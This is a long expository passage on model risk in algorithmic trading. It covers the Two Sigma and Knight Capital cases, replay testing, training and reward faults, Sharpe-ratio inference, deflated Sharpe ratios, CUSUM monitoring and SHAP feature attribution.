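The charges against the Two Sigma modeller concern changes of this kind. According to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), he led the firm to believe that his models produced unique forecasts when they were copying those of other models. In a September 2025 press release, *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that he changed the models' parameters after the firm had approved and released them, secretly tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform, and made further changes to hide the earlier ones once the firm had found him out. He was a fugitive when the office announced the indictment, and these remain allegations.

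Comparing the running parameters with the approved ones would catch a change made after release, but not a fault in a model that was approved on the basis of misleading tests, because the approved copy would have the same fault. Catching that fault requires someone other than the modeller to choose the test data. If a modeller can change the parameters again during the investigation, a comparison made in the afternoon may not show what was running that morning. A replay would not help without the approved parameters, because the altered model would reproduce its own trades.

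Staff caught the alleged scheme from the models' behaviour. According to the authorities, Stempel of Reuters reported, employees noticed in 2023 that the modeller's models correlated with others more than expected. Profit would have been a poor guide, because some funds gained from the altered models while others lost, as the SEC described in a January 2025 order against Two Sigma itself. Somebody watching only the funds that gained would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

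The case is weak evidence about neural networks. If the allegations are true, one person knew what the changes would do and concealed them. A model that anyone could read would have been just as vulnerable to such changes if nobody was comparing versions. Learned models make them easier to hide, though, because legitimate retraining also alters every weight at once, so another set of unfamiliar numbers attracts no attention.

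### Checking the data and the orders

The firm has to check whether the inputs were true when the model used them, not just whether they look plausible. Suppose the feed that carries the retailer's best bid froze at 10:40, when the bid was $100.00, while the feed for offers kept working. The price fell, and soon sellers were offering shares at $99.90. According to the model's inputs, it could buy at $99.90 and sell at once for $100.00, so it would have kept buying as the price fell. Each number was within its normal range, but a bid above the lowest offer is a well-known sign of bad data, and the timestamps would have shown which price was old.

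Even a proven data fault may not be the reason the model bought. The firm should replace the frozen bids in the record with the correct ones and run the model again. If it still buys, the frozen feed didn't cause the purchase, and the firm has to keep looking for what did.

Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of the trading in listed US shares, lost nearly $7.5 million to bad inputs in October 2011. After a weekend disaster-recovery test, one of its desks kept using the test data to generate live quotes on Monday morning. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) found that Knight had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data. Knight responded in part by adding a check of the test data to a checklist, but it did not ask more broadly whether it could stop erroneous orders from other systems.

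Reconciliation checks the records of what the model traded. The current position should equal the starting position plus everything bought minus everything sold, and the firm's figures should agree with the exchange's. For the retailer algorithm, that might be 3,000 + 9,000 − 0 = 12,000 shares. The firm should also compare the true position with the one the model was receiving as an input. If the fills never got back to the model, its input may have stayed at 3,000 shares, causing it to keep buying after it had passed its target.

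### Knight Capital, August 2012

Missing information about fills caused one of the best-documented failures in electronic trading. Knight's order router, SMARS, split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. It contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter stopped Power Peg once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

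In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code replaced Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A flag is a yes-or-no setting on an order. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When orders carrying the flag arrived on the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already full. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were full but did not pass this information to the router.

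In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders became more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with some $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short about $3.15 billion more. It lost over $460 million. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that the system couldn't match to a customer's order. The account collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the position came from.

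Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC's order does not give their reasons, but undoing the latest release is the natural response when trouble starts on release day. Removing the code failed because customers' orders still carried the flag, and only the new code could handle it safely. If Knight had first tested the old version on a few of those orders away from the market, it would have seen the danger. Comparing fingerprints across the eight servers would have revealed the missing code. The SEC also noted that Knight had no adequate control to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. When it announced the $12 million settlement, the SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control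 such risks.

Knight's failure involved no learned model. Its programmers could read every line of the code, and its staff still misjudged the problem while it was happening. Readable code doesn't guarantee a quick diagnosis, and some of the confusion blamed on black boxes would exist without them. But investigators could later trace Knight's loss to a flag, a counter and a server, and they may never get such a complete account of a failure inside a neural network. Knight also had a clear standard of correct behaviour, since a router with 212 orders to fill should not send millions. A similar standard usually exists for an algorithm that executes clients' orders. The retailer algorithm trades for the firm itself, so there is no client order to show whether 12,000 shares is too many.

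### Replaying the episode

FMSB considers reproducibility of a model's outputs under equivalent conditions a minimum requirement of validation. A firm investigating an incident should test this in two stages. First, it uses independent code to recalculate the features from the exchange's record of the morning and compares the results with the features in its log. It then feeds the logged features to the same version of the model, isolated from the rest of the system, and compares the resulting orders with those that reached the exchange.

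Replaying the raw data through the entire live system is easier but a much weaker test. If the system has a bug that swaps the bid size and the ask size, the replay will swap them again and match the original output perfectly.

If both stages match, the software around the model worked correctly, because the model received correct numbers and its orders came out unchanged. The retailer algorithm bought 9,000 shares because its weights, given correct data, favoured buying. The replay can't show whether this learned behaviour was wise.

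The firm can also run the previous version of the model on the same inputs. If that version would also have bought at 10:40, the latest update did not cause the purchase. If it wouldn't have, the update changed the behaviour, but that alone does not show a fault, because firms retrain models to change their behaviour. Cohen, Snow and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Black-box model risk in finance* that neural networks are sensitive to their starting weights and that training adds randomness of its own, for example by fitting the network to randomly selected observations. Two training runs on the same data can therefore produce models that act differently. A firm with enough time could repeat the training ten times from different random starts. If nine of the ten models buy at 10:40, something in the training data leads them to do so. If only the live model buys, the purchase is probably an accident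 of one training run.

### Why a replay may not match

Some algorithms draw their actions at random, and a replay will then produce different orders unless the log contains the draws. The firm can still test whether the recorded actions fit the probabilities that the model gives in the replay. If pᵢ is the probability of an immediate purchase at decision i, and the algorithm made n such purchases, the score is

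z = (n − Σpᵢ) / √(Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

Suppose the retailer algorithm made 360 decisions in six minutes, each with a 0.35 probability of a purchase. The expected number of purchases is 126, with a standard deviation of about 9. A count of 135 would be unremarkable, but 190 is about 7 standard deviations above the expected number, and the firm should look for a fault in the step that turns probabilities into orders.

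Random draws can also help a trading model learn. *Adaptive Execution* (2012) describes a trader who does not know how strongly its orders move the price and can learn this faster by sending larger orders than currently look best. In the paper's simulations, a policy that explored in this way did better than one that acted only on its current estimates. A risk manager may be unable to tell such an order from one with a misplaced decimal point, so the firm should record in the log which orders were exploratory. Many firms will prefer to explore only in the simulator.

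Models that learn while trading create another obstacle. If the weights change after every trade, the model that acted at 10:40 is no longer the one running at 10:50. To recover it, the firm needs either a copy saved at 10:40 or the morning's starting weights and every update up to 10:40, in order. In one of FMSB's illustrative cases, a currency dealer updates all its forecasting and risk models on live data. FMSB wants such a firm to run the same implementation tests on these models as on any other model that updates in real time, and to add real-time controls to detect errors.

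Tiny differences in timing can matter. Suppose two messages from different feeds reached the live system 40 microseconds apart, and the replay file reverses them. The model may then give 0.599 where it gave 0.601 live, and a rule with a threshold of 0.6 will send no order. If the replayed model keeps its own count of its position, that missing order will alter the decisions that follow. The firm can avoid this by feeding in the recorded position at every step, so that it tests each decision separately.

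The last limit is that recorded prices reflect how other traders responded to the orders the algorithm really sent. If the previous version would have sold 300 shares at 10:41, no record exists of what would have happened next. *A simple learning agent interacting with an agent-based market model* (2022) describes the same limitation in training on a fixed price path, where an agent can push the price down without affecting the next price it sees. Running the previous version can therefore show where it would first have acted differently, but not how much money it would have made.

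### When an algorithm reacts to its own trades

A policy that takes its own price impact for a market signal can pass every check so far. Suppose an algorithm buys 80 shares for every cent the price has just risen, and every 100 shares it buys push the price up by one more cent. A chance rise of one cent makes it buy 80 shares. These add 0.8 cents, which makes it buy another 64 shares, and so on. If k is the number of shares it buys per cent and λ is the rise in cents per share bought, the total rise in cents is

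1 + kλ + (kλ)² + … = 1 / (1 − kλ), as long as kλ < 1

Here kλ = 80 × 0.01 = 0.8. The chance rise of one cent grows to five cents, and the algorithm buys 400 shares because of it. Now suppose that fewer shares are on offer, so that 100 shares move the price by 1.5 cents. Then kλ = 1.2, and each round of buying is 20% larger than the last until something outside the model stops it. The code and the weights are the same in both cases. (The example assumes that the impact doesn't fade. In real markets part of it usually does, which makes runaway buying less likely.)

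The input check finds nothing wrong because the prices are real. The replay matches because the recorded prices already contain the effect of the algorithm's purchases. FMSB presents its version of this loop as a potential risk and does not report that it has happened. The Knight case shows how far one firm can move prices. In 37 stocks, Knight's erroneous trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%. A trend-following algorithm could not have detected from those prices that a broken router was behind them.

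To test for the loop, the risk manager can start with the algorithm's share of trading volume. A loop is unlikely at 1% but a serious possibility at 40%. The firm can also estimate how much its own purchases raised the price, subtract that from the recorded prices and check whether the model still buys. This requires a good estimate of λ. Pausing the algorithm for a minute is a more direct test. If the price stops rising whenever the algorithm stops buying, the algorithm is probably the cause. In the retailer example, the price fell during the first six minutes of buying, so a loop driven by rising prices can't explain those purchases. It could explain why the algorithm was still buying after the price started to rise.

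### Faults made in training

Some faults leave no error in the live system because they happened before the model went live. In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,045 episodes with one-sided buying into a falling price were technical faults. Suppose that 30 of those faults lay in data, code or configuration and 20 in training, and that the checks find 27 of the 30 but none of the 20. Suppose also that sound episodes always pass. Then 1,018 episodes pass every check, and 23 of them are faults. A clean result therefore lowers the probability of a fault from 4.8% to 2.3%, and 20 of the 23 remaining faults come from training.

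A common training fault is to include data that would not have been available at the time of the trade. Suppose a developer rescales each price by subtracting that day's average. In the training data, the average subtracted from the 10:40 price includes prices from that afternoon. A price far below that average will usually have risen by the close, so the model learns to buy when the rescaled price is low, and it performs very well in testing. In live trading, the afternoon prices aren't available yet, so the system subtracts the average so far. The rescaled price has the same name and a plausible value, but it no longer contains the information that made it useful.

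Cohen and colleagues warn that leaks can also arise when developers split data into training and test sets. They describe a related problem in which historical option data list stale quotes as live. Prices can then appear to offer a riskless profit, which a trading system may learn to pursue. If this happened here, the training data would contain errors like the frozen bid at 10:40, and the model would be repeating what it learned from them. To test for both problems, the firm can rebuild the training data using only messages that had arrived by each moment, remove the stale quotes, retrain the model and see whether it still buys.

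A wrongly coded reward can do as much damage. Suppose the reward counts every change in the value of the shares held, measured at the latest trade price. An algorithm that holds 12,000 shares buys 100 more and moves that price up by one cent. The existing holding gains $120 on paper, while the higher price adds only $1 to the cost of the purchase. Training will favour policies that raise the price by buying, even though much of the gain would disappear when the firm tried to sell. Cohen and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an agent that learned to hedge under badly modelled transaction costs and then performed poorly.

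Simulators often fill orders too generously. Suppose the algorithm places an order to buy 100 shares at a bid where 1,500 shares are already waiting. A simple simulator fills it as soon as anyone sells at that price. On a real exchange, the order normally has to wait until the 1,500 shares ahead of it have traded or been cancelled. Suppose someone sells at the bid on ten occasions. On seven, the price then rises by a cent, and on the other three, the selling continues and the price falls by a cent. The simulator fills all ten orders, for a total gain of four cents a share. The real exchange may fill only the three orders placed before the price fell, for a total loss of three cents a share. The policy learned to leave orders at the bid because doing so was profitable in the simulator. Comparing simulated fill rates with live ones should reveal the fault fairly soon.

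Market impact is another common omission. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) attributes part of the gap between simulated and live results to training environments that ignore the effect of the agent's own trades, and offers environments that include it. The learning agent in the 2022 study learned to trade significantly smaller amounts when other traders in the simulated market reacted. An agent trained without such reactions may send large orders that look like a fault but are what its training rewarded.

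### When the fault is the strategy

In all these examples the model does what it was trained to do. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which an agent trades in a simulated market where price impact is non-linear, meaning that doubling an order does not double its effect on the price. The agent had to start and finish with no shares, but it still found ways of trading with a positive expected profit. It did so without knowing the market's formula and even with a fairly small training set, provided that prices were not too volatile.

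In a simplified example of this, not taken from the study, each order permanently moves the price by 0.1 cents times the square root of its size, so an order for 100 shares moves it by one cent and an order for 900 by three. An agent buys 100 shares nine times, with the price paid rising from 1 to 9 cents above the starting price in one-cent steps, an average of 5 cents above. It then sells all 900 shares in one order, which lowers the price from 9 cents above the start to 6. Even if it receives only 6 cents above the starting price for every share, it makes one cent a share, or $9, entirely by moving the price.

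How the firm should classify this behavior depends on facts outside the program. If real prices don't respond in this way, the agent has exploited an error in the simulator, and the strategy will probably lose money in live trading. If real prices do respond this way, the profit may be real and repeatable, but a regulator might well treat the trading as manipulation, which would also make the strategy unsound. The weights and the result of every replay could be identical in both cases.

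A fault is a departure from what the owners intended, so the risk manager needs to know what they intended. Often the only record of this is the reward formula, and a model can score well on that formula in ways the owners never wanted. The owners can help by writing down, before training, how they expect the model to make money and what it should never do. They might write, for instance, that it should profit from forecasting prices and not from moving them. The risk manager can then compare the model's behaviour with a record that is independent of the training procedure.

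If the frozen feed did cause the retailer algorithm's buying, it also led to a $30,000 profit, and somebody will probably suggest reproducing the effect on purpose. That would be a new strategy, and the only evidence for it would be one morning's profit.

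## Telling skill from luck in the profit record

A model can pass every check for a technical fault and still be profitable only by chance. To judge whether it is, the firm needs to know how much the model has earned, how steadily and for how long, and how many other models its developers tried before choosing this one. The arithmetic is fairly simple, but slower strategies often need years more of results before anyone can tell skill from luck.

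### The Sharpe ratio and its margin of error

The usual measure of a profit record is the Sharpe ratio:

SR = (average return − risk-free rate) / standard deviation of returns

Average profit grows in proportion to time, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of time. There are 252 trading days in a year, so multiplying a daily Sharpe ratio by √252 gives the annual ratio. Suppose the retailer algorithm has made an average of $2,500 a day, with a standard deviation of $20,000. Ignoring the risk-free rate, its daily Sharpe ratio is 0.125 and its annual ratio is about 2.

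Any measured Sharpe ratio is partly luck. If daily returns are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio measured over T years is about 1/√T. After one year the standard error is 1, so about one worthless strategy in six will show a ratio of 1 or more. The standard error is 0.5 after four years and about 16 for a single day. A $30,000 day, about 1.4 standard deviations above the retailer algorithm's average, is almost no evidence about whether the algorithm has become better or worse.

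### How long a failure can go unnoticed

Suppose a strategy had an annual Sharpe ratio of S until the market changed, and its true ratio is now zero. It will still have plenty of profitable months. The firm collects T years of new results and wants to stop a healthy strategy no more than 5% of the time, so it acts only if the new ratio falls below S − 1.645/√T. It also wants to catch a dead strategy 80% of the time. A dead strategy's measured ratio varies around zero with a standard error of 1/√T, so the cut-off has to be at least 0.842/√T. Setting the two expressions equal gives

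T = (1.645 + 0.842)² / S² ≈ 6.2 / S² years

A strategy that used to have a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about six years of new results, one that had a ratio of 2 needs about 18 months, and one that had a ratio of 10 needs 16 trading days.

The formula assumes that returns are independent, volatility is stable and extreme days are rare. It also assumes that the firm knows the former ratio exactly, that the strategy failed completely on a known date and that the firm checks the results only once. Most of these assumptions are optimistic. If the strategy's ratio halves instead of falling to zero, the firm needs four times as long, or about 25 years if the ratio used to be 1.

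Published estimates are just as discouraging. According to *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019), a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs 43 years of backtest data before an investor can be 99.9% confident that the result isn't noise. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, estimates that a strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 needs about 11 years to meet the common standard of a result two standard errors above zero. Even then, it would fall short about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time with the 5% test above would take 17 years.

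A firm can judge a fast strategy sooner because it makes more trades. Suppose the average profit per trade is 2% of the standard deviation of profit per trade. With 2,500 independent trades a year, the annual Sharpe ratio is 0.02 × √2,500 = 1. With 250,000 trades it is 10. The firm needs about 15,500 trades to recognise a failure in either strategy, which takes six years for the slower one and 16 trading days for the faster one. Trades count separately only if their results are independent. All of the retailer algorithm's purchases after 10:40 depended on the same price rise, so they count as little more than one trade.

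### The best of many trials

These calculations apply to a strategy that somebody chose before seeing its results. Developers of learned models rarely work that way. They try different features, network sizes, training periods and random starting weights, and keep the version that does best. If they test N independent, worthless strategies on the same data, the best one is expected to show a Sharpe ratio of about

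SR₀ = σ × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant (about 0.577) and e is about 2.718. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve. With one year of data, σ is 1 for worthless strategies. For 1,000 of them, the formula gives 0.423 × 3.090 + 0.577 × 3.376, or about 3.25.

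| Worthless strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio, one year of data | Expected best Sharpe ratio, five years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.25 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.7 |

Keeping some data aside for a final test helps, but a large enough search can still find models that pass it by luck. Smith (2019), in *Be Wary of Black-Box Trading Algorithms*, generated 100 random variables and used pairs of them to build 9,900 models of the S&P 500 share index. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the index in 2016, the year used to fit it, and −0.54 in 2017. But six models with correlations above 0.90 in 2016 did even better in 2017, so they would have passed the final test. The example exaggerates the danger somewhat because Smith predicted the level of the index, which is easier to match by accident than daily returns are,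 since two series that drift over time can easily look related.

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct a strategy's record both for the number of trials and for returns that don't follow a bell curve. If sr is the strategy's Sharpe ratio per day, sr₀ is the expected best from the formula above, also per day, and n is the number of days, then

DSR = Φ( (sr − sr₀) √(n − 1) / √(1 − a·sr + (k − 1)·sr²/4) )

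Here a is the skewness of the returns, which is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and k is the kurtosis, which rises as extreme days become more frequent and equals 3 for a bell curve. Researchers usually ask for a result of at least 0.95.

Gencay's experiment illustrates the correction. A language model, OpenAI's gpt-4.1, composed 100 trading strategies for shares in large American companies from a fixed menu of features, and the system recorded every test. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 on data from 2017 to 2021, with a standard error of about 0.45. If it had been the only strategy tested, that would be overwhelming evidence of skill. But the best of 102 recorded trials would be expected to reach 1.21 by luck alone. The strategy was only about 1.07 standard errors above that figure, which gives a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.86. From 2022 to 2025,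 its Sharpe ratio was 0.18 and it earned 4.7% in total, while holding the shares earned 40.8%.

A deflated ratio of 0.86 means that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio was only 1.21 would show a result below 1.69 about 86% of the time. It does not mean that the strategy has an 86% chance of working. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) makes this mistake when it takes a low deflated ratio to mean a 40% chance that the true Sharpe ratio is above zero. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026) include misread p-values among five recurring errors in the use of Sharpe ratios. To see why this matters, suppose 1 in 20 of the strategies a firm tests works, and that 80% of those and 5% of the worthless ones pass the test. Out of 1,000 strategies, 40 good ones and about 48 worthless ones will pass.

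### What the firm has to record

To deflate a Sharpe ratio, the firm needs the number of trials and the daily returns of every one, including those that developers abandoned after a few minutes. It can't reconstruct these from memory later, and developers have a reason to undercount them. The simplest solution is Gencay's, which requires every test to run through one program that keeps count. The firm should also record which backtesting software it used, because the same strategy can have materially different Sharpe ratios in different software, even after it has passed every correction for multiple trials (*Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting*, 2026).

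Counting the trials is hard because many of them are nearly the same strategy. Treating a thousand versions of a model that differ only slightly in one setting as a thousand independent trials would set the bar too high. The South African study sorts its trials into clusters with similar returns and counts the clusters, so the result depends on how the researcher draws them. *Conditional inference on the asset with maximum Sharpe ratio* (2019) instead estimates the winner's true ratio directly, adjusting for the researcher having picked it because its measured ratio was the highest.

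The same records allow a test for overfitting. Gencay divides the returns from the design period into 16 blocks. For every possible choice of eight blocks, he finds the strategy that did best in them and checks its rank in the other eight. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of cases in which the winner ends up in the bottom half. In a search for strategies among 39 exchange-traded funds, this probability was 0.80, and the winning strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 0.37 to −0.23 on later data. But for the 1.69 strategy the probability was only 0.01. That strategy stayed ahead of the other candidates, but most of them lost money and it didn't earn much itself.

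None of these corrections can detect data leakage. When Gencay gave a strategy the next day's returns, it had a Sharpe ratio of about 35 and a deflated Sharpe ratio of 1.00.

### Watching a live record

A firm won't wait 18 months and then look at the results once. It will look every day, and if it applies the 5% test afresh each time, it will sooner or later reject every strategy it has, including the good ones. A sequential test allows for repeated looking. One of the best known is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which manufacturers have long used to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. Each day the firm divides the day's profit by its usual standard deviation to get x, and updates a running total:

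C(today) = max(0, C(yesterday) + m − x)

The constant m is halfway between the average x of a working strategy and the average x of one that has stopped working, which is zero. For the retailer algorithm, m is half of 0.125, or 0.0625. While the algorithm works, the total tends to fall by 0.0625 a day but can't go below zero. Once it stops working, the total tends to rise by 0.0625 a day. The firm investigates when the total exceeds a threshold h.

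Luck moves the total by about 1 a day in either direction, 16 times as much as the drift. A low threshold therefore produces many false alarms, while a high one takes a long time to reach. The following figures for the retailer algorithm come from a standard approximation that assumes daily returns are independent and follow a bell curve.

| Threshold h | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a complete failure |
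|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.3 years | 7 months |
| 20 | 5.3 years | 10 months |
| 25 | 11 years | 14 months |

If one algorithm gives a false alarm every eleven years, a firm with 200 similar algorithms will get about 18 a year. At a threshold of 15, it would get 87. How quickly the firm detects a failure depends on the strategy's Sharpe ratio. If the firm accepts one false alarm every eight years, detection takes about 25 trading days for a strategy with a ratio of 10 and about a year for one with a ratio of 2.

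### Steady profits that hide a large loss

Some strategies, such as selling insurance against a market crash, earn a little almost every day and very occasionally lose a great deal. Suppose a strategy makes $10,000 on a normal day, with a standard deviation of $40,000, and loses $6 million on one day in 500. On average it loses about $2,000 a day. But it has a 60% chance of avoiding the large loss for a full year, and its Sharpe ratio for such a year will be about 4. The CUSUM total will stay low until the day of the loss, and the deflated ratio will look excellent unless the developers tried a very large number of alternatives.

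*The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier* (Bailey and López de Prado) calculates how much longer a record must be when returns have negative skewness and fat tails. With a daily ratio of 0.125, a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 30, the term under the square root in the deflated ratio rises to about 1.49, so the firm needs about 50% more data. Volatility also clusters, and *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives the error of the Sharpe ratio for that case. But the firm has to estimate skewness and kurtosis from the record, so if the $6 million loss hasn't happened yet, the returns look normal and the correction has no effect.

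A learned model can adopt such a strategy without anyone choosing it. If the training data contain no crash, selling protection against crashes appears to make money without risk, and training will favour it. The firm is more likely to find the danger in the model's positions than in its profits. It can calculate how much those positions would lose if prices fell by 20% overnight, even if it doesn't understand why the model holds them.

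### Changing markets and changing models

A long record covers several kinds of market, and an average over all of them may not describe any of them well. Suppose a strategy earns money in turbulent markets and nothing in calm ones. During a long calm period, a CUSUM test will probably signal a failure, and the firm may stop the strategy shortly before it would have become useful again. Testing each kind of market separately leaves little data for each test, as separate baselines do. It also gives the strategy's owner an excuse, because somebody can nearly always define the kinds of market so that the bad months don't count.

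Frequent retraining leaves each model with a very short record. If a firm retrains every week, each version has five days of results, and the standard error of its annual Sharpe ratio is about 7. A week of results could reveal that a strategy had failed only if its earlier ratio was about 18. The firm can instead combine the records of successive versions, but this tests the training procedure rather than the model now trading, and a good average could easily hide one faulty version. If developers retrain several times and release the version with the best recent results, the firm should also add each attempt to its count of trials.

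### How learned strategies perform on new data

*Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (Deep, Deep and Lamptey, 2025) tested a procedure for training a simple reinforcement-learning agent to choose which of five hand-written trading patterns to act on in 100 American shares. The agent trained on 252 trading days and was tested on the next 63. Both periods then moved forward by 63 days, and this was repeated to give 34 test periods between 2015 and 2024. The agent earned 0.55% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 0.33. The p-value was 0.34, so chance could easily explain the result.

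Deep and colleagues estimate that they would need about 540 test quarters for an 80% chance of confirming an effect of that size. The usual formula for a single series of returns gives about 270, which is still more than 67 years. They also report that the agent lost an average of 0.16% a quarter in 2015–2019 and gained 0.60% a quarter in 2020–2024, and they suggest using it mainly in volatile markets. The evidence for that advice is weak because the difference between the two periods was not statistically significant. The two averages also imply an overall gain of about 0.24% a quarter, but the study reports 0.14%.

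Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, ran a much stricter test on language models that read company news and predict share prices. They fixed their hypotheses and methods in advance, hid the companies' names from the models and locked away the price data for January to July 2026 until the plan was final. They measured success by the information coefficient, the correlation between a model's ranking of the shares and the ranking of their actual price moves. The model they trained themselves scored 0.055 and 0.065 in two validation quarters. In the locked test it scored 0.020, which was not clearly different from zero.

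Three commercial models seemed to do better, with coefficients of 0.074 to 0.077 for the price move between the previous close and the market's opening. Their coefficients were about zero for the move after the opening, which a trader could still have captured by buying at the open. None of the planned strategies held up after the researchers accounted for trading costs and applied the deflated Sharpe ratio. The researchers also searched the validation data for conditions in which the signal worked especially well. They found some with Sharpe ratios of up to 6.8, but these also failed in the locked test.

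Gencay repeated the search for share strategies with a second language model, Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5. Its best strategy fell from a Sharpe ratio of 0.44 to −0.33. Five shorter searches with gpt-4.1 found similar strategies, and all five made money on the later data, with ratios between 0.59 and 0.70, but none passed the deflation test. Four or five years of data can't confirm a moderate edge even if it exists, so failing the test doesn't prove these strategies are worthless. However, simply holding the same shares earned a ratio of 0.60.

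Many published results still lack such corrections. *VST* (2026), a paper on AI agents that look for trading signals, reports a Sharpe ratio of 0.71. This is the median of the best 20 out of 852 candidate portfolios, and the paper acknowledges that this selection inflates it.

The strict tests all cover strategies that trade once a day or less often, and a firm with a profitable high-frequency model has little reason to publish its record. The tests are therefore poor evidence of how often professional models fail, but they are better evidence of how reliable validation results are. Dehkordi and colleagues chose their model based on two good quarters, with more safeguards than most firms are likely to use, and it still lost more than two-thirds of its measured accuracy.

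### Are results enough?

A few weeks of live trading can show whether a fast model earns more than chance would allow. The live data didn't exist when the developers chose the model, so their search can't have fitted the model to that data. On this question, the Dutch high-frequency firms that saw little need for explanations are largely right. Smith's claim that nobody can tell a useful pattern from a useless one inside a black box is too strong for a model that makes thousands of independent trades a day. An economic explanation would add little to the evidence from that many trades.

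For slower models, profits are much weaker evidence of skill. In Gencay's test on exchange-traded funds, a portfolio with random weights gained 23% over nine years of held-out data. A software developer who had worked at a high-frequency firm in Chicago told Hansen and Borch about colleagues hired to recreate machine-learning strategies that had made money elsewhere. The recreated strategies seldom worked as intended, and the results looked random to him.

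Even a long and profitable record can't show that the profits are lawful or likely to continue. Profits from manipulation, or from algorithms that have learned to collude, may be as steady as profits from good forecasts. The steadiest records may also belong to strategies that risk a large loss but haven't had one yet.

An explanation would help with some of this, mainly because the firm would know when to expect the profits to stop. It can also reduce the number of trials, since a developer who starts with a definite idea and tests it once doesn't have to discount the result for repeated trials. But an explanation can't replace results either. Every strategy in Gencay's searches was a readable list of features and rules, and each trade in the study by Deep and colleagues came with a reason in plain English. Gencay also wrote a rule-based system for trading gold and knew exactly how it worked.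 It made 34% between 2007 and 2016, then lost 13% over the next nine years, while gold gained 257%.

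## Finding which inputs drove a trade

The risk manager still doesn't know why the retailer algorithm stopped selling at 10:40. A replay can confirm that its weights led to the purchases, and a long profit record can show whether such purchases tend to be profitable, but neither identifies the inputs responsible. To find them, firms usually use feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its inputs. SHAP, the best-known method, produces a short list for each forecast, such as "order-book imbalance +0.10, recent price move +0.04". These numbers depend on choices that the list doesn't show.

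### Shapley values and the baseline

SHAP uses a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players according to what each adds. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate it with a parliament of 100 members, in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has two. No party can win a vote alone, but any two can win together, so each party's Shapley value is one third.

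For a model, the features are the players and the output is the payoff. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in a group S are known. The Shapley value of feature i, out of n features, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of features that excludes i, and |S| is the number of features in the group. This is the same as revealing the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much the output changes when i is revealed.

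Suppose the model behind the supervised forecast of 0.64, which led to an order for 100 shares, had only two features, imbalance and the recent price move. With neither known, the forecast is the average, 0.50. It is 0.58 with imbalance alone and 0.52 with the price move alone. Imbalance adds 0.08 if it comes first and 0.12 if it comes second, an average of 0.10. The price move adds 0.02 or 0.06, an average of 0.04. SHAP would therefore report a base value of 0.50 and contributions of +0.10 and +0.04, which add up to 0.64. Imbalance's contribution is more than twice as large, but the order needed both features, because the hand-written rule buys only above 0.6 and neither feature alone would have lifted the forecast that far.

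A model can't run with a feature missing, so the software fills the gap with values from a baseline, often a sample of past data. For a linear model, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, set out, this gives feature i the attribution

φᵢ = βᵢ (xᵢ − μᵢ)

Here βᵢ is the feature's weight, xᵢ is its current value and μᵢ is its baseline average. If imbalance has a weight of 0.2 and a current value of 0.5, its attribution is +0.10 against the past year, when it averaged zero, and zero against the first hour of that morning, when it averaged 0.5. Both figures are correct. The first helps explain why the forecast differs from a typical one, and the second helps explain why it differs from the forecasts before 10:40, which is what the risk manager wants to know. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey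 (2026) conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions such as the choice of baseline, and that anyone who reports an attribution should state them.

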